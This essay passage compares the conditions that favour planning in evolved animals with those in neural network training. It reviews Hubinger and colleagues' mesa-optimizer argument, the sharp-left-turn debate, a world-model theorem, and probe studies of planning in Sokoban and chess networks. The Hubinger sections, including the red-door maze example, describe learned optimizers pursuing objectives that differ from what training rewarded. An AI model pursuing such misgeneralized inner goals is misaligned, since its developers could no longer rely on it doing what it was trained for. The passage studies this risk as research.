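These results show that prey in patchy surroundings need to respond to the predator, but they are weaker evidence that prey need to plan. Mugan and MacIver's habit-driven prey couldn't react to anything once it had set off, whereas even a cockroach changes course when it feels a puff of air. A fairer test would compare planning with rules such as "if the predator comes round one side of a rock, leave by the other". The number of cases such rules would have to cover favours planning. On a grid of 225 cells, the prey and the predator can occupy 50,400 pairs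 of positions, and an animal can't learn the right move for each by trial and error if most errors kill it. But a few general rules about keeping cover between itself and a predator might handle most of these cases.

The simulations also favoured planners by giving them a perfect map, accurate knowledge of the predator's behaviour and time to think without penalty. But a real animal might search more cleverly than Mugan and MacIver's program did.

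### The move onto land

The simulations follow up an earlier argument about when vertebrates began to plan. As *A short natural history of mental time travels* recounts, Malcolm MacIver and colleagues argued in 2017 that some fish left the water because of what they could see above it. Even clear water dims and scatters light, so most things a fish can see are already within striking range. Above the surface, it could see at least a hundred times as far. Insects had lived on land for some 50 million years by then and were not used to vertebrates hunting them.

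Mugan and MacIver date the great increase in visual range to around 380 million years ago. A fish often has about a second to respond to what it sees, and the Mauthner cells in its brain trigger a very fast escape. An animal on land could have a hundred times as long. Seeing farther gave animals time to plan, and vegetation and uneven ground made planning worthwhile by offering a choice of routes. When Mugan and MacIver sorted their maps by how closely the gaps resembled those in real habitats, planning had a clear advantage in the maps that resembled land, especially savanna-like ones with clusters of open and closed ground. It had none in those that resembled coral reefs and salt marshes. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in maps that resembled sparse coastal waters, so the contrast between land and water is less sharp than Mugan and MacIver suggest.

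Seeing far on land does not seem to be enough for planning. Many reptiles have good vision, yet there is less evidence of planning in them than in mammals or birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles lack the computing power. The time needed to search a tree of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and warm-blooded animals have faster nervous systems. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, do not fit the part of the argument about land, because they live in water and yet Mugan and MacIver count them among the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning. They do fit the part about vision, since their sight is unusually sharp for invertebrates.

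Mugan and MacIver think that early mammals more likely began by planning routes around fairly stable things they located by smell, such as a predator's den or an insect nest, than by planning how to deal with predators. Habit would take over after some practice, so planning would be useful mainly when an animal entered new territory. They also suggest that brain circuits for planning routes later took on other tasks, such as making tools. Papineau similarly proposed that reasoning about space came first. Neither his proposal nor the simulations explain how a system for finding routes came to deal with apples and predators.

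### Evolving a bridge-builder

Mugan and MacIver gave their prey the ability to plan, whereas other researchers let selection act on the networks that control simulated animals to see what evolves. In *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours*, Robinson, Ellis and Channon (2007) gave simulated animals, which they call animats, the task of crossing a river. The animat has to collect stones and drop them into the water one at a time until they form a bridge. It drowns if it enters the water without putting down a stone, and it dies if it steps on a trap.

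Each animat had two networks. The first received only the kind of object under the animat and whether it was carrying a stone. Its outputs determined whether each kind of object was attractive, repellent or neutral, and when the animat picked up or put down a stone. The second network was a map of the grid. Attraction spread across it from cell to cell, except through repellent objects, and the animat always moved to the neighbouring cell where the attraction was strongest. Only the first network evolved. Robinson and colleagues adapted the second from a model that Yang and Meng had designed to steer robots around obstacles.

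Selection rewarded only reaching a resource on the far bank. In each round, three animats from a population of 250 faced the same map, and a child of the better two replaced the worst. When the only map had a river two cells wide, no animat ever scored, so selection had no successful animats to favour. Robinson and colleagues then added a map with a finished bridge and one with a river a single cell wide. Across 15 simulations, most animats could solve the easiest map after an average of 5,700 rounds. For the widest river, this took about 99,000 rounds on average, ranging from 13,000 to nearly 438,000. For most of that time, the animats' behaviour hardly changed. Then, by chance, an animat was born that could build the bridge, and its descendants soon took over the population.

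The successful animats behaved as if they had a plan. They headed for the nearest stone and avoided the river until they had picked one up. Then they headed for the resource, ignoring the danger of the water, and put the stone down when they reached the water. Robinson and colleagues tested one such animat on a wider river and moved a wall of traps into its path when its bridge was half finished. It immediately continued building in another direction.

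The evolved network did contain something like explicit goals. Making the resource attractive specified an outcome that could combine with any arrangement of obstacles on the map, which is how the animat got round the moving wall. But the researchers had supplied the network that found the route. The animat had no record that a stone dropped in water makes firm ground. It had four or so dispositions, such as being drawn to stones when it had none, which selection had kept because together they led across the river. If a stone could also have made a trap safe, the animat would have had no way to work this out. Robinson and colleagues point out that the animats couldn't search ahead through the results of their actions, because they had no information about what those results were.

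In *Evolving Robust, Deliberate Motion Planning With a Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*, Jolley and Channon later let the route-finding network evolve as well. They replaced the fixed rule for spreading attraction with nine adjustable numbers, which the program applied to every cell and its neighbours 50 times before each move. They ran each version of the experiment 100 times, with rivers up to three cells wide.

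| What evolved | Runs that succeeded | Average generations needed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The network that chooses what to want | 100% | 44 |
| The network that finds routes | 100% | 846 |
| Both together | 44% | 674 |

This is close to the "hammer and nail" hurdle that Papineau worried about. Selection could easily produce either network if the other already worked. When both had to evolve at once, it failed more often than not, because neither choosing sensible goals nor finding good routes helps an animat that can't do the other. Still, 44 runs succeeded, though Jolley and Channon had made the task much easier by supplying a map with one unit for every cell and leaving evolution only 53 numbers to set.

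Learning from others can also help a population master complex behaviour. *Discovering and maintaining behaviours inaccessible to incremental genetic evolution* (Borg, Channon and Day, 2011) compared populations that could imitate with populations that couldn't, using a modified version of the task. Only the populations that could imitate mastered the most complex behaviour. This agrees with Papineau's suggestion that social learning lets a population keep a skill that genes alone would rarely put together. It doesn't support his further idea that imitation led to reasoning about means, because the animats copied a way of behaving.

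### What the studies varied

*Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* examines the pace of environmental change more directly. It describes populations that evolved in environments that stayed the same, changed between generations or changed within a lifetime, and it measured both deaths and success in finding food. But its agents learned by adjusting stored values and could not plan. The table compares it with the other studies.

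| Study | New options or situations | Harm from errors | Goals | Cost of thought | Selection over generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | One or two actions and rewards | Lost reward | One reward loses its value | Fixed error per step | No |
| Keramati and colleagues | Number of options varied | Lost reward | One reward loses its value | Varied with the rate of reward | No |
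| Mugan and MacIver | Cover and sight varied | Capture always fatal | One throughout | Depth varied, but free | No |
| Robinson and colleagues | New layouts and wider rivers | Water and traps always fatal | One throughout | Free | Yes |
| *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* | Pace of change varied | Some errors fatal | Not varied | No planners | Yes |

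None of these studies let the amount of planning evolve by selection while also accounting for the time or energy that planning uses. Mugan and MacIver's simulation could be adapted to do this if offspring inherited their parent's planning depth with small variations and each imagined situation used up time or energy. It would also need prey with inherited rules for reacting to the predator, since otherwise planning would again be competing against a strategy that can't respond to the predator.

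None of these studies varied how harmful a mistake was while keeping everything else the same, although the rehearsal view depends on the harm mistakes cause. The largest gap is in the goals tested, since the simulated prey only had to reach safety and the animats could score only by reaching the resource. By the storage count given earlier, an animal with one goal gains nothing from a shared model of what its actions do.

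## Do the same conditions hold when neural networks are trained?

Each simulated animal had one goal, but people who train neural networks can set a different goal for every task. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program scores the outputs and changes the parameters to improve the score. Training thus selects parameters by their effects, much as natural selection does with genes. Either process can produce a large store of responses that have worked, or a system that works out what to do from a goal. If the conditions that would favour such a system in an animal also occur in training, there is some reason to expect means-end reasoning in trained networks too.

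### Networks that search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the argument that later writers have defended or attacked. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally among possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A training program is an optimizer because it searches among possible parameters. If the network it produces also searches, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever led to good scores in training, which may differ from the score itself. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he cares about the distinction because once a network selects from a large space of options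 by some criterion, that criterion greatly influences what the network does.

A learned optimizer is close to a means-end reasoner, but a system can be one without being the other. A network might search by one fixed objective and be unable to use its information about its actions for anything else. It might also rank its options by stored values, as an animal with Spurrett's common scale does, without predicting their outcomes. And a creature that knows only one way to get what it wants can reason from end to means without searching.

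Whether a network is an optimizer depends on how it works internally, not on how it behaves, so observers have the same difficulty with networks as with rats. Hubinger and colleagues admit that nobody has a general, precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Their argument was theoretical, and they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

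### Dividing the work between training and the network

Good performance requires selecting good behaviour from many possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Training can make the selection beforehand by tuning the network's responses, or the network can make it each time it acts. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training can supply them and the network need not search. The best chess and Go programs of the time relied on a tree search that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well.

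Their formula says how much of the work the network should do. The best amount is the value of *x* that maximises

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

where the symbols are:

- *N*, the number of situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour;
- *P*, the total selection that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- *x*, the selection that the network itself applies in each situation;
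- *f*(*x*), the share of *P* it takes to produce a network that can do this much.

Training has to spread the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) over all *N* situations, while the network can apply all of *x* to its current situation. The sum is largest when one more unit of *x* would take *N* more units of training. It is therefore worth putting more training into the network's own search when there are more situations.

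Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², for example, the best *x* is half of *N*, up to a limit of 100, where search takes up all the training.

| Situations | Best *x* | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
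| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

This choice of *f* favors search, because a tiny amount of search then requires almost no training. If the network instead needs 2,000 units of training before it can search at all, it should do no search until there are about 90 situations. With 100 situations, search would raise the total only from 100 to 105.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. If 1,000 situations fall into ten recognisable kinds, with one good response to each, *N* is in effect 10. Mugan and MacIver's prey might likewise have managed with a few rules about cover. The formula also assumes that, because search is a general method, a search procedure takes about the same amount of training however varied the task is. But a planner has to know what its actions do, and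 it has more to learn if their effects also differ between situations. As with animals, variety favours planning only where actions keep their usual effects.

A network might learn to search even without variety. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that has to get through one long, complicated maze. A general routine for finding paths takes much less description than a list of every turn. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, the network may learn the routine and so be able to solve mazes it has never seen. In the storage count for animals, a single goal favoured habits. But the animal had to store the result of every action, whereas the network gets the maze's layout from its input and needs to store only the routine.

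### The conditions one by one

The table lists the conditions that favour planning in animals alongside their counterparts in training. The entries in the last column are all arguments, not experimental results.

| Condition | Counterpart in training | Expected effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many goals | Instructions, or tasks with the goal in the input | Favours working out actions from any goal, without requiring a lasting one | Inference from the storage count |
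| Too many situations to store | Varied tasks and new environments | Favours search, unless a few rules cover the tasks | Argument of Hubinger and colleagues; the exception is inference |
| Costly errors | Reward only for the first attempt; steps that nobody can undo | Favours predicting results, if the situation is new | Inference from the rehearsal view |
| Cost of thought | Limits on network size and on computation per decision | A tight limit on size favours compact search; a tight limit on computation favours stored responses | Argument of Hubinger and colleagues |
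| Learning from observation | Pretraining on human text | Supplies general information without trial and error; predicting people may favour search | First part inference, second part argument of Hubinger and colleagues |

It is easy to train a network on varied goals. In goal-conditioned training, part of the input specifies the goal, such as which object a simulated robot should fetch. With 100 situations, four actions and 1,000 goals, storing a separate habit for each combination of situation and goal would take 100,000 entries, while a shared model would take only 1,400. The difference will be smaller in a real network, which doesn't keep its habits in a table and can treat similar instructions alike. The learned optimizer's objective is fixed in its parameters, whereas an instruction puts the goal in the input, so a network can pursue one goal and then an unrelated one. Training on instructions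 may therefore favour explicit goals in the sense that matters here, even if the network has no standing goal of its own.

Developers often keep some environments out of training and use them as tests. Such a test can reveal that a network relies on stored responses, but it doesn't change the network's parameters. The pressure to do more than store responses comes from variety during training, because when tasks seldom repeat, a network can improve only by learning what carries over from one task to another. Developers add some further selection when they train several versions and keep the one that does best on the held-out tasks.

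Training that penalises errors favours planning, but only if the situations are new. In the earlier case with five untried actions, suppose a training episode allows five attempts and rewards eventual success. The blind learner and the planner then both earn the full reward of 1. If only the first attempt counts, the planner earns 0.7 on average and the blind learner 0.2. But if the same situation keeps returning, training will store the right action in the parameters, and even a network that can't plan will earn the full reward.

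Catching a bad step before taking it is especially useful in long tasks where mistakes cannot be undone. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ends the attempt, a network that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 37 per cent of its attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish about 90 per cent. A stored habit of caution may also prevent some of these mistakes.

Of these conditions, the resources needed for thinking differ most between animals and neural networks. An animal needs energy to maintain its brain tissue, whereas developers usually fix a network's size before training. The network then uses the same amount of computation whether its parameters store responses or predict results, so planning requires almost no separate upkeep. However, parameters that serve planning can't also store responses. A network with a fixed number of layers can also do only a limited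 amount of computation before each output, so it can't think longer about a hard choice unless it can record intermediate results and use them later. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expected memory to favour learned search. They expected a penalty on computing time to favour rules of thumb worked out in advance, during training.

Papineau's animals had serious difficulty learning from observation, but networks don't. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in vast amounts of human writing. A sentence about a coconut that fell into a fire and burst open can change the network's parameters, even though the network has never opened a coconut. Hubinger and colleagues add that people search for ways to get what they want, so a network that predicts people may need to represent that search and could use the same machinery to produce its own outputs. Another possibility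 is a verbal form of blind mimicry, in which a network that has read thousands of plans for moving house writes another without working out whether the steps would succeed.

### Cheap failures, gradients and designers

An animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry cannot learn from the mistake, and its death changes the frequency of genes in the population only slightly. When a neural network fails during training, the failure changes that network's parameters, and it tries again. This removes much of the advantage that planning has under the rehearsal view. A developer could train a network many times on every arrangement of prey and predator in Mugan and MacIver's grid, until it had stored a good response to each one.

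Being able to fail safely also helps a network learn to plan, because it can find out what its actions lead to, like the rats that explored an empty maze. So safe failure favours stored responses only where the training situations resemble the ones the network will meet later.

How training changes a network also affects Papineau's "hammer and nail" hurdle. Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and then adjusts all the parameters at once. Let *a* stand for how well a network predicts the results of its actions and *b* for how strongly these predictions influence its behaviour, and let the benefit be *a* × *b*. If both are exactly zero, a small change in either alone brings no benefit, so gradient descent changes neither. But networks normally start from small random values. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and the step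 size is 0.1, each step makes both a tenth larger, and they pass 1 after 25 steps. If *b* starts at −0.1 instead, so that the network acts against its own predictions, both shrink towards zero. A large network will contain many such pairs, and some will start with matching signs.

Two interdependent parts are therefore much easier for gradient descent to develop than for selection among random mutations. The difficulty grows with the number of parts. If planning needs five, all at 0.1 and useless separately, the first step changes each of them by only 0.00001. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this difficulty as "reachability". Gradient descent finds a planner only if a path of almost continuous improvement leads to it, and a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it is of any use.

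Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck favours compact procedures such as search. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets each parameter directly. The human genome is less than a gigabyte, while a network with 100 billion two-byte parameters is 200 gigabytes. A network can therefore store far more ready-made responses than genes could specify, and training may never require more than it can store.

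Finally, designers can supply a part that evolution would have to produce, as Jolley and Channon did when they let only one of their two networks evolve. Chess programmers likewise wrote the tree search themselves and used training to improve how the program evaluates positions. Supplying the search guarantees that the system plans, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the network then gains less by learning to search. If designers supply only the goal, through an instruction, the network has to find the means.

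### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Most of the published dispute over the evolution analogy concerns two further claims. One is that a network's goals will differ from what its developers trained it for, just as people use contraception even though selection favoured reproduction. The other is that a network's abilities will at some point grow very suddenly, as human abilities did. Proponents call this the sharp left turn. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that a learned optimizer is possible.

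In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that training lacks. An animal learns all its life but passes on only its genes, so what it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates a second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Culture allowed people to keep some of this learning. If they kept only a ten-thousandth, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Developers don't run a learner for billions of steps, delete it and slightly change its starting point. Pope says that to reproduce what happened in evolution, they would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective ignored human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run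 without supervision.

This is a good argument against expecting a jump for the same reason as in the human case, but a much weaker one against expecting training to produce planners. Pope thinks training is more like learning within a person's lifetime than like evolution, and people learn a great deal about planning in that time. If Heyes is right that children learn causal reasoning from other people, Pope's comparison gives us more reason to expect networks to plan.

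One can also question Pope's historical account, since other animals pass on learned habits too, as blue tits did with opening milk bottles. A defender of Pope could reply that such traditions soon stop improving and give each generation the same advantage, while humans keep adding to what earlier generations learned.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that people will write the learning algorithm of any system with general human-like intelligence, as they have written the successful ones so far. Engineers likewise designed machines with flapping wings rather than breeding them. In his view, automated search is best for procedures that are very complicated but quick to run, such as recognising a truck in a picture, whereas learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take a long time to run. A procedure that emerges inside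 a network may also be slow, because it has to be built from the operations the designers provided. For example, the network may have to sort a list by multiplying matrices.

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the programmers' code, and learning in a lifetime with training. The engineers then take the place of natural selection, which has no counterpart inside training. But he objects only to the automatic discovery of a whole learning algorithm, and he doesn't think reasoning requires that. He thinks a system that learns from rewards can learn a chain of reasoning the same way it learns a sequence of actions. This view is closer to Lind's than to Papineau's.

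In a later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes replies that Pope's account of culture explains how people pass ideas on, but that progress also requires them to select the good ideas and build on them. Evolution selects by results alone, so it can solve only problems that allow an enormous amount of trial and error. People can also judge an idea by whether it makes sense and fits what they already know. A network that acquired this kind of judgement could go well beyond its training data without new experiments. The rehearsal view requires the same ability on a smaller scale, since an animal that rejects a bad action in thought has judged it without trying it.

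*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tries to reconcile the two by considering how closely somebody supervises the learning. It retells Byrnes's story of Ev, a designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. Developers who check a network's progress every day supervise far more closely than Ev does, although the difference shrinks the longer they leave the network to work alone.

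Other critics focus on goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for people to depart from. That is true, but the case for planning requires only that selection keeps some traits and loses others. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) concludes that, so far as the analogy holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them for. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by replacing natural selection with a breeder who chooses the traits. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker expects training to repeat what happened in evolution and produce inner goals that bear no resemblance to the outer score. The other, Simplicia, replies that developers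 routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for.

Simplicia's reply is fair for behaviour on familiar tasks, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, so only a maze with a blue door would reveal which goal the network had. They also expect training to favour goals that are easy to compute with. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Papineau explained in much the same way why people want food, warmth and sex. So the conditions that favour planning don't determine which goals the planner will have.

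### Pretraining and then long tasks

Developers now commonly pretrain large language models on text and then train them with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the network attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Byrnes describes a version that uses problems with known answers, so a program can check the results. Systems trained this way write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. He reported in early 2025 that they had improved on new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they did slightly worse in fields such as poetry.

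The combination matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, just as selection did with Robinson and colleagues' bridge-builders. If an untrained network has a one in a million chance of completing a task by luck, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If pretraining raises that chance to 1 per cent, at least one of the 64 will succeed about 47 per cent of the time. From text in which people reason about means and ends, a network can learn a rough version of a procedure that reinforcement learning alone would take far too long to find.

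Written reasoning also changes the division of work in Hubinger and colleagues' formula. They observed in 2019 that developers used vastly more computation to train most networks than to run them, which favoured stored rules of thumb. A network that can write at length, then reread and revise its work, can do more of the selecting itself. Long tasks favour networks that do this, especially when the tasks differ from one another and early mistakes harm the final result. Long tasks also bring practice somewhat closer to Pope's third condition, because the network works for longer before anyone intervenes.

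Pretraining also reduces the benefit of learning means-end reasoning. In his earlier essay, Byrnes considers a system that has to read a biology textbook and then answer a quiz. The more biology it knows beforehand, the less it gains by learning from the book. Similarly, a pretrained network starts with a huge number of solutions that people have already worked out, and for many tasks one of these will do. Training that rewards the final result gives a network the same reward whether it predicted where its steps would lead or followed a familiar solution, so it favours means-end reasoning only on tasks where the familiar solutions fail.

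## What trained networks show about planning and explicit goals

A network that carries out long tasks might have learned what its actions lead to, or it might have learned only a very large set of responses that work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) partly settled this question in *General agents contain world models* by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned what its actions lead to, whatever its design or training. They were arguing against Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whom Sterelny cites on layered control, who held that an intelligent system needs no internal model because it can use the world itself as one.

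### The world-model theorem

The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of parts that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth, *n*. Some goals can be achieved in more than one way. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer.

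The agent need not be perfect. If its error rate is *δ*, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let *P̂* be an estimate that an outsider works out purely from the agent's choices. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

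Each *P* is a piece of general information with a probability attached. Richens and colleagues call an accurate estimate of all these probabilities a world model.

Suppose an action works half the time and the agent's error rate, *δ*, is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth *n* = 51, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true probability. At depth 201, it is within about 0.05. An agent with an error rate of 0.9, which does only a tenth as well as possible, must handle goals of depth 451 to guarantee an estimate within 0.11. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information if it has some success at very long tasks. For nearly perfect agents, the estimate's error shrinks faster with depth, roughly as *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome follows an action 1 per cent of the time, the estimate at depth 51 could be wrong by two percentage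 points, so the agent might have no information that the outcome is possible.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. To find out how often shaking a tree brings down apples, an experimenter could describe two goals that both require ten shakes. The agent achieves one if apples fall at most *r* times and the other if they fall more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one of them. If apples fall 70 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance of at most six falls and a 62 per cent chance of at most seven. As *r* increases through the series, a perfect agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" until *r* reaches seven and then switches. A switch at seven implies that the probability is between about 65 and 74 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the experimenter learns less from each series.

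Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such information if it must achieve every goal with its next move. An agent choosing between a lever that gives food 90 per cent of the time and one that gives it 30 per cent only has to pick the better lever. It would make the same choice if the figures were 60 and 50 per cent, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability.

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires an error rate below one half, and the apple example suggests why. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would succeed half the time whatever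 the truth about the tree, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. It would therefore meet the standard for these goals at an error rate of one half without knowing anything about apples.

Real agents may not meet the standard. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random movement through an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee does not ensure that an accurate world model can be recovered from them. The world model the researchers recovered was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved with depth at about the predicted rate.

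### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table of responses, with an entry for every goal and every history, would also satisfy the theorem, which concerns only what the agent does. An outsider could work out from the table how often shaking brings down apples, but nothing in the agent would combine that fact with another. In Papineau's terms, the agent must have general information, but all of it could be contained only in dispositions.

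The best reason to expect something better than a table is that the table would be so large. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and even the narrower set his proof needs grows exponentially. If the number only doubled with each extra step, there would be more than a million goals at depth 20. A network with limited room would have to let many goals share the same information, as in the storage count for animals. This is a good argument about storage, but it isn't part of the proof.

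The theorem is even less informative about explicit goals, because it assumes them. It takes the goal as an input and applies to an agent that already acts well on any goal from a large set. It therefore can't explain how an agent came to have exchangeable goals, or show that an agent has any goal when nobody supplies one.

This also limits what the theorem can contribute to the evolutionary question. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal that risked death if it failed would have to succeed at such tasks the first time, and would therefore need a world model. They think this could remove the need to explain advanced cognition by scarce resources or complex societies. But danger alone doesn't make an animal competent, since the animal may die. Danger also doesn't give the animal many different long tasks to perform. Theories about food and social life are attempts to explain where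 those tasks came from, so the theorem supplements them more than it replaces them.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses its information to plan. They have done this most thoroughly with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level is lost.

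In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on 900,000 levels, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off and a little for each step. Its memory had the same layout as the grid, and it ran several rounds of computation before each move. After a billion training steps, the best version solved 99 per cent of levels that were not used in training. A network with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent in the same set-up. When the researchers gave their networks extra time to compute before the first move, success on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent.

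This evidence came only from behaviour, and a network might also use extra time to apply rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design, trained on 250 million moves. They used probes, simple classifiers that read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

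A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also intervened. They built levels that the network could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then added activity that the probe decoded as "never" on the squares of the short route and as directions onto the long one. The agent now walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. With random activity of similar strength, the figures were 28 to 34 per cent for walking and 4 to 32 per cent for pushing. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit from waiting.

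Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Altering the network's activity changed a box's direction as intended 49 per cent of the time. Some failures occurred where the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate was 82.5 per cent.

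They also found that the network sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it circled than at other times. The circling therefore probably gives it time to compute, much as rats early in training pause at the junction of a maze. When the researchers trained a network with a lower penalty for standing still, it spent more of that time standing still rather than walking.

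*Pacing outside the box*, an account of the replication, calls the network a mesa-optimizer. That seems premature, because a mesa-optimizer has to search among options. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares rival plans by their value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. The network may just keep improving a single plan.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains how the network builds its plans. It found that the network stores future pushes in separate parts of its memory according to their direction. The connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position. The network uses them to extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, while obstacles suppress the route. This is good evidence that the network holds explicit general information,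 at least within Sokoban, because it can use the same fact about pushing at every square, in layouts it has never encountered, and whether it is planning forwards or backwards.

The designers deserve some of the credit, because they chose a network that applies the same connections at every square. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, a network whose memory was not laid out like the grid solved only 74 per cent of levels, and a smaller network of that kind did no better when it waited.

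### Did variety make the difference?

Training on Sokoban met two of the three conditions expected to favour planning, new situations and errors that the player couldn't undo. It didn't meet the third, varied goals, because the task is always to cover the targets, even though their positions differ between levels.

Guez and colleagues came close to testing whether new situations matter by training a larger and a smaller network on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. After training on 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels for a network to progress gradually to the hard ones.

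So variety helped, but this experiment measured how many levels the networks solved, not whether they planned. A network could also do well on new levels by learning better rules of thumb. Researchers could test whether plans appear only with enough variety by applying Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions to networks trained on each number of levels. Bush and colleagues list the role of the environment and of the network's design as a question for future work.

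The larger of the two networks had more room to memorise, but it was better at levels it hadn't seen. This doesn't fit the prediction that a tight limit on size favours compact search over stored responses. However, the larger network also did about three times as much computation, so its advantage may have come from having more time to work out a route.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess program. The full program runs a search that programmers wrote, but Jenner and colleagues examined the part that proposes a move from the position alone. They chose puzzles that have one best sequence of moves and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

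Jenner and colleagues found that a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from a chess network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. To test for a causal role, they replaced the activity on individual squares and measured how much the network's choice of move changed. Replacing the activity on squares involved in later moves of the solution had unusually large effects. They also found components that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, as working back from a result would require.

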